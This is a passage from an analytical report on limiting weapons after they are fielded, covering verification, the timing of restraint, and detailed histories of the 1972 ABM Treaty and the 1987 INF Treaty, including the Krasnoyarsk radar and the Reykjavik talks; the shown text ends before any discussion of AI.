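# Arms control after a weapon has been fielded, and what it implies for AI

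## What it means to limit a weapon that already exists

Arms control is restraint that states exercise together over which weapons they develop, how many they hold, where they put them and how they use them in war. It is uncommon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the American defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022) say one reason is that the rivals who most need an agreement usually find it hardest to trust each other.

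Limiting a weapon is harder once it exists. A government that has paid for a missile, trained crews to fire it and written it into its war plans has more to lose by giving it up, and it cannot be sure that its rival will do the same. Late restraint here means a limit that states agree to after they have built, deployed or used a weapon. A weapon is fielded when an army has issued it to its units or has it ready to issue.

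Autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on, have made the question current. Campaigners have sought a ban since 2012, hoping to get one before any army used such weapons, but they did not get it in time. Ahead of a treaty conference in November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that these weapons are already here and spreading fast.

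### Where a limit can fall

A weapon moves through research, testing, production, deployment and use, and states can limit it at any of these stages. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies near the beginning, by keeping most states from getting bomb technology. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 applies to testing. The Outer Space Treaty limits deployment by forbidding nuclear powers to station warheads in space, while letting them keep warheads on the ground. Once a weapon has been fielded, a test ban may still delay the next model, but states can limit the existing one only by agreeing to stop making it, hold fewer, get rid of it or use it less.

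States can limit a weapon they already have in four ways. A ban on use lets them keep their arsenals. When states agreed the Geneva Protocol against gas warfare in 1925, several great powers, including France, declared that it would stop binding them towards any enemy who broke it, so each could still reply with gas. A cap on numbers lets everyone keep the weapon but stops them racing to have the most. The naval powers capped their largest warships at Washington in 1922, mainly to avoid an expensive competition. A ban on possession goes furthest, since states have to destroy what they own and stop making more. Rules on how soldiers use a weapon allow it in some circumstances and forbid it in others. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, restricts them where civilians are concentrated but leaves them lawful against enemy troops.

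Some of these kinds of limit are harder to get than others for a weapon already in service. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, the law scholar Watts (2015) reviewed the record from poison and the crossbow to blinding lasers and found that states have occasionally accepted rules on the use of widely deployed weapons but resist outright bans for long periods. In Scharre and Lamberth's survey, however, the outright bans mostly held, while rules that let submarines or bombers attack only some targets broke down in wartime as commanders widened the list. So the limits that states most readily accept on weapons they already have may also be the most likely to fail in war.

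Many of the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked even though their rules were very complicated. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the fact that only two parties had to agree, and that the rules governed what each side built and deployed in peacetime, when neither side risked losing a battle by obeying them.

### Finding out whether the other side complies

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep to their agreements mostly because they fear retaliation in kind, and much less because they fear breaking the law. If that is right, each side has to be able to see what the other is doing. Verification is how one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. A state can do some of this from outside a rival's territory, using its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Anything the sensors miss requires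 on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place where the other state might be making or keeping banned items.

Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Analysts can count launchers in satellite photographs, but the photographs do not show which warhead a missile carries. A treaty that banned only the nuclear version would therefore need inspectors close enough to examine the warhead itself. Several Cold War treaties avoided this problem by limiting whole classes of missile, whatever they carried. The two sides gave up some conventional missiles that a narrower rule would have let them keep, but each could check that the other was complying.

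Inspections give more certainty than satellites, but monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets and leave the inspected state less safe. Scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), written for the Secure World Foundation, a space security organization, draws on interviews with 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts about how arms control treaties come about. Almost all of them raised verification, which Bennett describes as perhaps the hardest single part of a treaty to negotiate and carry out. Negotiators can agree on a text sooner if they leave verification out, but states will then agree to give up less.

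Even without inspectors, the richer members of a treaty can use their intelligence services to monitor compliance. Inspection raises members' confidence in what they think they know, but it does not oblige anyone to act. Some of Bennett's interviewees had known of states that were quietly breaking treaties that included verification, and governments do not always think a public confrontation is worth the trouble.

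Fielding a weapon probably makes verification easier in some ways and harder in others. A deployed missile comes with bases, launchers and crews, which are easier to find from orbit than a research programme. But a state that has been producing a weapon for twenty years has also had that long to hide some of its stock, and inspectors have to start from that state's own account of what it has.

### Early or late

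In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma facing anyone who tries to govern a new invention. Early on, control is possible, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on weapons tend to focus on one of these two problems or the other.

The argument for limiting a weapon early is that fewer people stand to lose from the limit. Before a weapon enters service, no regiment operates it, no budget pays for it and no war plan depends on it. Scharre and Lamberth add that it may not yet have officials inside the ministry whose job is to defend it. Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives) show how states can resist limits once a weapon is in service. Watts notes that the United States, Russia and China, which had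 invested most heavily in both, were especially resistant to banning them, even as the stigma grew. But he also describes widely deployed weapons as "by no means prohibition proof", citing the same two weapons, since many other states joined bans on both.

The argument for limiting weapons late is that people know more about them by then. The usual example is the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates tried to regulate several weapons that barely existed. They agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, expecting more accurate airships soon. By 1907 France and Germany had made progress in the air and would not ratify a renewal. Britain, which had refused the first ban, now wanted the second because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. The 1899 delegates also banned shells filled with poison gas, although the American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan,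 objected that nobody could yet prove such shells inhumane, since nobody had developed them. Early in the First World War, Germany released its gas from canisters, which the ban did not cover.

People who draft a limit after a weapon has been fielded have to guess less. They know how the weapon injures people and affects battles, and usually how to counter it. Scharre and Lamberth point to the bans on mines and cluster munitions, which are worded as flat prohibitions but have complicated exceptions in their definitions. Drafters can write such detailed exceptions when the weapon already exists. For a weapon that does not exist yet, Scharre and Lamberth recommend a rule about its purpose, such as a ban on lasers meant to blind, because any technical detail is likely to be wrong.

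History offers some support for limiting weapons after they have been fielded, but less than it first appears to. Bennett concludes that the overwhelming majority of successful treaties followed a disaster or responded to one that seemed imminent. The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, in *Regulating new tools of warfare*, finds that states banned most weapons only after war had shown the harm they caused. But Bennett picked ten treaties for close study partly because states had ratified and complied with them, so the sample cannot show how often late attempts fail. States have also made very few early attempts to compare with the late ones.

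Knowledge of how a weapon performs can also make it harder to limit. If a war shows that a weapon is disappointing, or more trouble than it is worth, its owners can give it up. If the war shows that the weapon wins battles, a ban becomes unlikely. Gas roughly followed the first pattern and the aeroplane the second, but nobody at The Hague in 1899 could have known which weapon would follow which. The difficulty of limiting a weapon late therefore depends less on the date than on what the generals have learned about it in the meantime.

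In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), published on the Red Cross's law-and-policy blog, Neil Renic argues that the best chance to limit a weapon comes in a short "viability window", when a battle-ready version is about to arrive. By then the danger is concrete enough to move governments, but none of them relies on the weapon yet. His example is blinding lasers, which states dismissed as science fiction for years. They took the idea of a ban seriously in the mid-1990s, when such lasers were close to going on sale. This is only one example, and Renic himself calls it an imperfect analogy for autonomous weapons, since permanent blindness horrified people in a way that a drone strike without a pilot may not.

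Early rules can also help later ones, even when they are poorly targeted. In 1868 nineteen European states renounced small exploding projectiles in a declaration at St Petersburg. Thirty years later Britain was making the dum-dum bullet for its colonial wars. The bullet expanded in the body but did not explode, so Britain could say it had kept to the letter of the declaration. In 1899 delegates at The Hague decided that the dum-dum violated the principle behind the declaration and banned it, and by 1907 Britain had accepted the ban. Soldiers were already using the dum-dum, but the earlier rule about a closely related bullet made it easier to restrict.

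Part of the disagreement is about whether to count from when a weapon is built or from when it is first used in battle. At a seminar at the University of Oxford, Renic separated rules that come before a weapon's first use in battle, rules that come while it is new and not yet in wide use, and rules that come after long and wide use. The ban on blinding lasers was early by that measure, but late if we count from when the weapon was built. Counting from first use would also make every treaty on nuclear missiles early, because no state has ever fired one in war, even though the two superpowers had built thousands and arranged their whole defence around them. Building is the better starting point for asking whether states can give up weapons they already have.

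### What counts as success

A signed treaty may change nothing. Bennett separates procedural success, where negotiators finish a text, from substantive success, where enough states ratify it to give it legal effect or it visibly changes how states behave. Scharre and Lamberth use a stricter test based only on conduct, which requires states to show restraint in what weapons they develop, how many they produce, where they deploy them or how they use them.

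Whether a limit restrains states is a stricter and better test than whether it is legally in force. The balloon declaration of 1907 is, as Watts notes, technically still in force, but it never significantly restricted bombing from the air. The nuclear test ban of 1996 has never entered into force, yet by Bennett's count in early 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested nuclear weapons since states adopted it.

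An agreement therefore counts as a success here if it changed what states built, kept or used, even if it later collapsed. A treaty that held for twenty or thirty years still kept weapons out of service for that time. But it is hard to tell how much a treaty changed, because no one can observe what states would have done without it. States readily ban weapons they no longer want, and a treaty that bans weapons already due to be scrapped changes very little. The most useful evidence is often whether someone in the military wanted to keep the weapon and was overruled.

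One objection to calling a rule a failure at a fixed date is that later lawyers may still use it. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules of air warfare that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. No government adopted them. Yet the League of Nations invoked them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a court in Tokyo treated them as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Such later use is a good reason to keep studying a limit after it fails, but it does not make the 1923 rules a success, because they did not protect cities in the Second World War.

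Failures of arms control are as useful as successes for working out causes. Even if every treaty that worked had a clear definition of its weapon, that would not show that a clear definition is enough for success. States knew what a submarine was, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, and the limits on submarine warfare still collapsed.

This report compares five successes: the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1993 convention on chemical weapons, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Blinding lasers are the unusual case, because manufacturers had built them and offered them for sale but no army had used them in war. The report compares these successes with three failed attempts, on submarine warfare, missiles with multiple warheads and biological weapons.

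## The ABM Treaty of 1972 and missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it stayed in force until June 2002. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow when it signed, so it was clearly limiting a weapon it had fielded. The United States was at a slightly earlier stage, with one site under construction and a second just started.

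### What each side had built

Interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads and destroyed incoming warheads by exploding near them. The Soviet Union began installing such missiles around Moscow in the middle of the decade. Late in 1966, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described six complexes under construction about 80 kilometres from the centre of the city, each with 16 launchers and its own radars. Robert McNamara expected all 96 launchers to be working by 1970 or 1971.

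Some American officials doubted that the Soviet missile defence would be much use. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff wrote in May 1966 that a "very small number of missiles" with decoys could probably overwhelm it, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). It later emerged that the Soviet designers had prepared for only six or seven incoming missiles. By August 1970 the CIA had noticed that the Soviets were cutting back their plans. Its analysts thought this was probably because the Soviets knew a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the defence, according to declassified files cited in William Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001).

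The United States had been working on missile defence since 1955 and had spent about $4 billion on research by the middle of 1967. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building. McNamara opposed this, but in September 1967 he announced a light system, later named Sentinel, to protect American cities against the few missiles that China might one day have. Nixon renamed it Safeguard in 1969 and proposed twelve sites, some to protect the silos for American Minuteman missiles.

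### Why a defence could mean more missiles

McNamara based his objection to missile defence on deterrence. He thought the Soviet Union would not attack as long as the United States could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return, and he assumed that Soviet leaders wanted the same assurance about their own forces. An American defence that stopped a large share of Soviet warheads would take that assurance away, so the Soviets would add missiles until as many warheads got through as before. Both countries would have spent a great deal, and a war would kill about as many people as it would have without the defence.

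The United States was already planning more warheads in response to Soviet missile defences. The State Department official Jeffrey Kitchen (1966), reviewing the Pentagon's plans for the Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet defence programme was the main influence on the design of American forces. The Pentagon planned to go from about 1,400 missile warheads to more than 4,000 by 1972 by putting several warheads on each missile, without adding launchers. Because new missiles took years to develop and nobody could be sure how much the Soviets would build, it was preparing for a large Soviet defence that might never appear.

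A defence could also make a crisis more dangerous. A system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country could fire back after its enemy struck first. So even a modest defence could look like preparation for a first strike. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, raised this worry in November 1969, saying that a thin American system might grow into one that made a first strike easier.

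The arithmetic also favoured the attacker. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors and fires two at each incoming warhead in case one fails. It can engage 50 warheads, so a 51st gets through even if every pair succeeds. To stop it, the defender has to buy two more interceptors, and the attacker can cancel those by buying one more warhead. The defender can therefore keep pace without outspending the attacker only if two interceptors cost no more than one warhead. Decoys make this worse. If four convincing decoys accompany each warhead, on average only ten of the 50 objects the defender can engage are real warheads. Burr's collection *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (2000) shows that even the companies designing the American system believed its radars could not tell decoys from warheads.

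McNamara put the cost of the Moscow system at no less than $15 million per interceptor on its launcher, including the radars and everything else. Using two interceptors against each warhead would therefore cost $30 million. Kitchen's paper gives a Pentagon estimate of $5 billion for 150 large Soviet missiles with six warheads each, or about $5.6 million a warhead, so the defender would pay more than five times as much as the attacker. If each launcher had two spare missiles, the cost of an interceptor would fall to about $6 million and the ratio to roughly two to one, although McNamara doubted that crews could reload in time to matter. All of these figures are American guesses about Soviet prices, so they show only the rough scale.

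The advantage of the offence was less certain than people often suggest. Earlier Pentagon studies had found that an American defence would cost two to ten times as much as the Soviet missiles needed to overcome it. By late 1966, according to Kitchen, the Pentagon thought the two costs were about equal, partly because it had raised its estimates of what the defence could do. At equal cost, a defence would still make the United States no safer if the Soviet Union were willing to pay for the extra missiles, but the argument for the offence's advantage then depends on a prediction about what Soviet leaders would do.

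Supporters of a defence made a different prediction, or at least did not want to rely on McNamara's. In 1967 McNamara presented one scheme costing $12.2 billion and another costing $21.7 billion. Time's *The ABM* reported that they might cut American deaths in an all-out war from 120 million to 40 million or 30 million. Those estimates held only if the Soviets did not respond, and McNamara said they were certain to. The case for a defence against China was stronger. He calculated that a limited system costing about $4 billion might prevent all American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles, and China could not quickly build hundreds more.

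### The negotiation

Johnson wanted an agreement because he did not want to pay for a missile defence and feared that conservatives would punish him if he gave one up without the Soviets doing the same. He raised it with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Over lunch, McNamara explained to Kosygin why defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

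Kosygin refused to discuss limits on defences except as part of the whole arms race, because he thought offensive weapons were the main problem. He was also shocked that McNamara had argued in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper, which he considered a commercial approach to the question. A State Department summary, the *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, records Johnson and McNamara insisting that they wanted to limit both kinds of weapon. But at lunch on the second day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin said he saw no real prospect of disarmament while the war in Vietnam went on and the Middle East remained unsettled.

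McNamara then announced Sentinel, and used much of the speech to explain why a large defence would be a mistake. In Time's *The Missing Card*, an American defence expert said the decision was really diplomatic, because the United States needed something to bargain with. By the time Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, Johnson was about to leave office.

Nixon wanted a defence more than Johnson had, but he had trouble getting one through Congress, where opponents doubted that Safeguard would work and feared that it would speed up the arms race. In August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 on money for the first two sites, in North Dakota and Montana, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in Helsinki that November.

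Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, treated Safeguard largely as a bargaining chip. By January 1971 Kissinger's staff estimated that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles from the worst attack they expected by 1979. They still advised going ahead because the programme might influence the Soviets, but they feared that Congress would cancel it before it could.

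The Americans used this bargaining chip clumsily. In April 1970 they offered to let each side defend only its capital, apparently expecting the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped Nixon ask Congress for more sites. The Soviets liked the idea, since it let them keep the system around Moscow. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, worried that the news would leak and turn Congress further against Safeguard. In March 1971 the Americans asked for four sites to the Soviets' one, which the Soviet delegates thought absurd. The Americans came down to three sites and then to two. In August Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites" and could not understand how he had come to accept the offer to defend only capitals.

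It is hard to say how much Safeguard helped as a bargaining chip. Soviet delegates worried about it and wanted it limited. But the Soviets had already accepted very low limits in principle in 1970, and most of what the Americans gave up was a programme that Congress was unlikely to fund.

### The terms

The treaty allowed each country two defended areas at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and each country could keep up to 15 additional launchers at its test ranges. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow, and the Americans kept theirs at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Congress closed Grand Forks within a year or two.

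The two governments also agreed not to develop, test or deploy missile defences that were mobile on land or based at sea, in the air or in space. They could not transfer their missile defences to allies, give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test anti-aircraft missiles for that purpose. Either country could withdraw if it decided that its supreme interests were at stake.

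The treaty's immediate effect in the United States was to end construction in Montana. Congress might have stopped the work anyway, so this is weak evidence that the treaty changed anything. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), a study of the Nixon administration's internal debates, provides better evidence. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had proposed putting several short-range interceptors beside every missile silo, while keeping the Soviets limited to Moscow. The plan would have required thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars. Nixon rejected it because he wanted an agreement and thought the Soviets would accept only equal limits.

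### Checking from orbit

The treaty provided for no inspections, so each country relied on its own national technical means, such as satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that satellites made the agreements of 1972 possible. A proposed freeze on missiles had failed in 1964, and the paper attributes the different result in 1972 to better surveillance. Before surveillance improved, checking compliance would have required foreign inspectors on military bases, which both governments saw as an opening for spies.

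Satellites could count launchers at fixed sites fairly easily, but the Soviet air defence network posed a harder problem. American intelligence agencies had disagreed in 1966 about whether a new group of Soviet missile sites, which they called the Tallinn system, could shoot down missiles as well as bombers. If anti-aircraft missiles could do both, the Soviet Union might turn its air defences into a national missile defence without building any new launchers.

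Limiting large radars offered a way round this. An interceptor cannot find a warhead by itself, so a large radar has to detect the warhead far away and track it. The intelligence agencies concluded that the Tallinn sites could defend large areas only if they received data from the big radars. These radars take years to build and are too large to hide from a satellite. By limiting them, the negotiators could keep either side from quickly connecting its smaller weapons into a defence of the whole country.

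The treaty limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, according to their potential. A radar's potential is its average emitted power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. The threshold was three million, which is the potential of a radar emitting 30,000 watts on average through an antenna of 100 square metres. Radars above the threshold were allowed only where the treaty specified, unless they tracked objects in space or helped to verify the treaty. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. The State Department (1972) explained in its letter sending the treaty to Nixon that this would make them less useful for defending the interior.

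If one side doubted the other's compliance, it could raise the matter in a new body, the Standing Consultative Commission. One government might describe what its satellites had detected, and the other could offer an explanation, but the commission could not punish either side.

Some American officials wanted a complete ban, which would have been easier to check because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard insisted on keeping test ranges and a working site so that the United States could improve its technology, and they accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating.

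### Stability or advantage

In the usual account, both sides had agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles because that made war less likely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) describes the treaty as recording a shared understanding that defences and offensive weapons are linked. Critics have read it in much the same way and disliked it for that reason. Spring's *The ABM Treaty* (1998), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, blamed McNamara for a policy meant to keep both countries essentially defenceless.

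Maurer found in the American files that officials had different reasons for wanting limits. The Secretary of State, William Rogers, and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted stability. Laird and Packard thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviets could build. They turned to strict limits when they realised that Congress would not fund their system, because a treaty could at least hold the Soviets back in the meantime. Kissinger wanted both stability and an American advantage, and told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

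Several of the treaty's terms fit this second motive. It did not restrict research, and it included a withdrawal clause because Pentagon and White House officials insisted on one, over the objections of the Soviet delegates and some Americans. The treaty gave Smith's camp the limits it wanted immediately and left Laird's camp the possibility of building a defence later.

Maurer has the better evidence on American intentions, since he relies on what officials told each other in private. He has less evidence on the Soviet side, where he calls the record limited and mixed. Semenov's statements in 1969 suggest that Soviet leaders had come to fear a race in defences, but they may also have feared losing it. Whatever each side hoped for, the treaty left both countries unable to protect their cities from each other. Nixon signed it even though he had never accepted vulnerability as a principle.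 This is encouraging for arms control in one respect, because the rivals did not have to agree on a theory of peace to reach a treaty.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the argument over space

In 1983 American satellites found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, but this one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it a violation. The Soviets let a group of American congressmen visit in 1987, and in 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviet Union then took it down.

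The radar rule made it possible to detect the violation years before the radar could operate. It was less effective at ending the violation, which took six years and a change of leadership in Moscow. The treaty exempted radars used for tracking spacecraft, and this gave the Soviets an excuse that no photograph could disprove, because whether the exemption applied depended on how they meant to use the radar.

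Meanwhile the Reagan administration was trying to loosen the treaty. In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. The treaty forbade either side to develop or test space-based defences. But it described a defensive system as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars, and a side agreement said the two countries would discuss any system using "other physical principles". Government lawyers argued that the ban on testing therefore did not cover the new technologies. Several of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed publicly. The State Department's 1972 letter supports the negotiators on deployment at least, since it says the treaty defined a defence by its function and would not permit the deployment of new kinds.

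Nixon had probably helped to create the confusion over how to read the treaty. In August 1971 he instructed his delegates to seek a ban on space-based defences, present or future. He also told them not to discuss future systems in detail, so that the Soviets would not notice American interest in land-based lasers. This left a thinner negotiating record. The treaty held through the 1980s partly because the new weapons were not ready to test. It still had some effect, since Reagan himself complained that the strict reading could delay his programme. The Clinton administration later returned to that reading.

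### Withdrawal and what followed

By the late 1990s American supporters of missile defence thought the technology was ready, and they worried about North Korea, Iraq and other states that might build a few missiles. President Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty, and Russia refused. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, workers broke ground within days on a site in Alaska that the treaty had banned.

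Maurer suggests that this was in some ways the natural end of the bargain, since Laird's camp had always meant the limits to be temporary. That seems too simple, because officials who hoped for a friendlier Congress in a few years did not plan for the limits to last thirty years, or for the Soviet Union to disappear first.

McNamara's prediction has had a mixed record since. Russia and the United States kept cutting their deployed warheads, with new treaties in 2002 and 2010, so the American withdrawal did not set off a quick race. But the American system was small. Its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fired two at each warhead, could engage only 22 warheads, far too few to stop a large Russian attack. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a new set of nuclear weapons, some of them designed to evade missile defences, and said they were Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

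The American plans are now much larger. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attack from any country, including major powers. The programme, now known as Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit, which the treaty would have forbidden. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion.

An interceptor in orbit can hit a missile soon after launch, before it has released its warheads and decoys, which removes one of the attacker's main advantages. But a satellite in low orbit is within reach of any given launch site for only a few minutes per pass. If one interceptor in 200 is in reach when a missile launches, and the defender wants two shots at it, each extra missile at that site requires 400 more interceptors. Supporters of the plan reply that reusable rockets and mass-produced satellites have made each interceptor much cheaper. Russia and China can still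 add missiles, and no treaty now limits how many interceptors the United States builds in response.

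## The INF Treaty of 1987 and intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it lasted until August 2019. In the ABM Treaty the two countries had mostly agreed not to build missile defences, whereas the INF Treaty made them destroy missiles that already had crews, bases and targets. The State Department's historians, in *Milestones*, call it the first treaty to require the destruction of existing weapons. The naval powers had already scrapped battleships under a 1922 treaty, but no earlier treaty had abolished a whole class of nuclear missile.

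### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing two old missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, with the SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads instead of one, and each could hit a different target. It was mounted on a vehicle, so its crew could hide it or move it quickly. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives its accuracy as about 300 metres and its range as about 5,000 kilometres.

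Western Europe had been within range of Soviet missiles for years. The SS-20 was alarming because it could reach London and Paris but no part of the United States except Alaska. Since 1967 NATO's policy had been to answer an attack at a matching level, but it had no missile in Europe to match the SS-20. If SS-20s struck Germany, an American president would have to reply with missiles based in the United States, and the Soviets might then fire at American cities. Europeans doubted that a president would take that risk. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the problem in a London lecture in October 1977, complaining that the superpowers had limited their longest-range missiles but neglected the ones aimed at Europe.

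On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers adopted the dual-track decision. They offered talks on reducing intermediate-range missiles and announced that the United States would station 572 new missiles in five European countries from December 1983. These were 108 Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that arc high and come down very fast, and 464 cruise missiles, which fly low on small wings like pilotless aircraft.

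NATO planned to deploy missiles in order to negotiate because it had nothing to trade. The Soviet Union was unlikely to scrap SS-20s in return for missiles that did not exist, but it might do so to stop new ones arriving on a known date. The plan's weakness was that European parliaments had to stand by it for four years, and if voters turned against the missiles, Moscow would get what it wanted without giving anything up. Some governments also wanted the missiles more than the talks. In *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), a collection of studies by historians, Oliver Barton writes that for Britain "arms control was the price, not the prize". Gassert, Geiger and Wentker argue in the same book that NATO's decision was at least as much about holding the alliance together as about the Soviet threat.

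The Pershing II frightened the Soviets most. They and the Western peace movements said it would land five to eight minutes after launch, while NATO's experts said 15 to 20. West German diplomats worked out in 1983 that most of the difference came from the time Soviet sensors would need to confirm a launch, about ten minutes. Soviet leaders would then have had only a few minutes to decide what to do.

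### From the zero option to the walkout

The Soviet Union at first refused to talk unless NATO revoked its decision, but it gave way in July 1980. On 18 November 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. As the Soviets saw it, they would be destroying hundreds of existing missiles while the United States gave up only planned ones. They proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side, counting British and French weapons in the Western total and allowing no new American missiles in Europe.

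Many people assumed that Reagan had designed his 1981 offer of zero intermediate-range missiles to fail, and support from Pentagon hardliners encouraged that suspicion. Gassert and colleagues think he meant it, since he disliked nuclear weapons all his life and never accepted the doctrine of mutual vulnerability. His motives mattered more later than in 1981, because he was still making the offer when a Soviet leader became willing to accept it.

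The first American missiles arrived in November 1983. On 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva, and the two sides did not discuss these missiles in 1984. In January 1985 the Secretary of State, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to start again, with parallel talks on long-range missiles and weapons in space. Gorbachev became Soviet leader that March.

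### Reykjavik and the package

Over the next 18 months the two sides moved closer. The Soviets agreed that some American cruise missiles could stay in Europe, and in January 1986 Gorbachev proposed removing all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from the continent. He also stopped insisting that British and French weapons be counted. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed that each country could keep 100 warheads on such missiles worldwide, none of them in Europe.

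But Gorbachev would not sign that agreement separately. He treated intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence as one package, and he wanted Reagan to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and complained in the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the package was aimed at "killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative".

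Gorbachev gave up the package four months later. Declassified records that the National Security Archive (2019) published when the treaty expired show how this happened. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum arguing for a separate deal on these missiles, mainly because of American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, and Yakovlev thought only a large Soviet initiative would get the administration to negotiate seriously. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would look bad in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day without objection, and Moscow announced the change on 28 February.

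After that the Soviets quickly made large concessions. In April Shultz asked them to include shorter-range missiles in the treaty, including the new SS-23. Soviet officials said the SS-23 flew only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty, but Gorbachev agreed to include it. In July he accepted a worldwide ban on both shorter-range and intermediate-range missiles, which meant he could not keep 100 warheads in Asia. The last obstacle was West Germany's 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles, whose warheads the Americans controlled. The treaty bound only the superpowers, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately, on 26 August, to dismantle them.

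### Why zero was easier to check than a hundred

If the Reykjavik ceiling of 100 warheads had stood, the Soviets could have kept 33 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. An American satellite photo of an SS-20 on a Siberian road would not have proved a violation, since the missile might have been one of the 33. To detect a 34th, the Americans would have needed to count every missile at about the same time, and Soviet crews had trained to move and hide them. Bases, spare parts, repair shops, crew training and test launches would all have stayed legal, and any of them could have helped conceal a few extra missiles.

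Because the ban was total, a photograph of a single missile was enough to prove a violation. A single test flight was also enough, because the treaty banned testing and production too. The ban also made hidden missiles less useful, since an army that cannot test a missile or train its crews in the open will gradually lose confidence that it works. A ban that covered only Europe would have lost much of this advantage, because crews could have moved SS-20s back from Asia in a crisis.

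The negotiators also banned the missiles whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to tell the two apart. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to keep some with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him.

The boundaries of the ban were harder to police. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the farthest distance of any test flight, which radars and satellites can measure. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance the missile could fly before its fuel ran out, which an observer cannot measure if tests end before then. The treaty also did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and it let each country test those from a fixed launcher on land.

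### The inspectors

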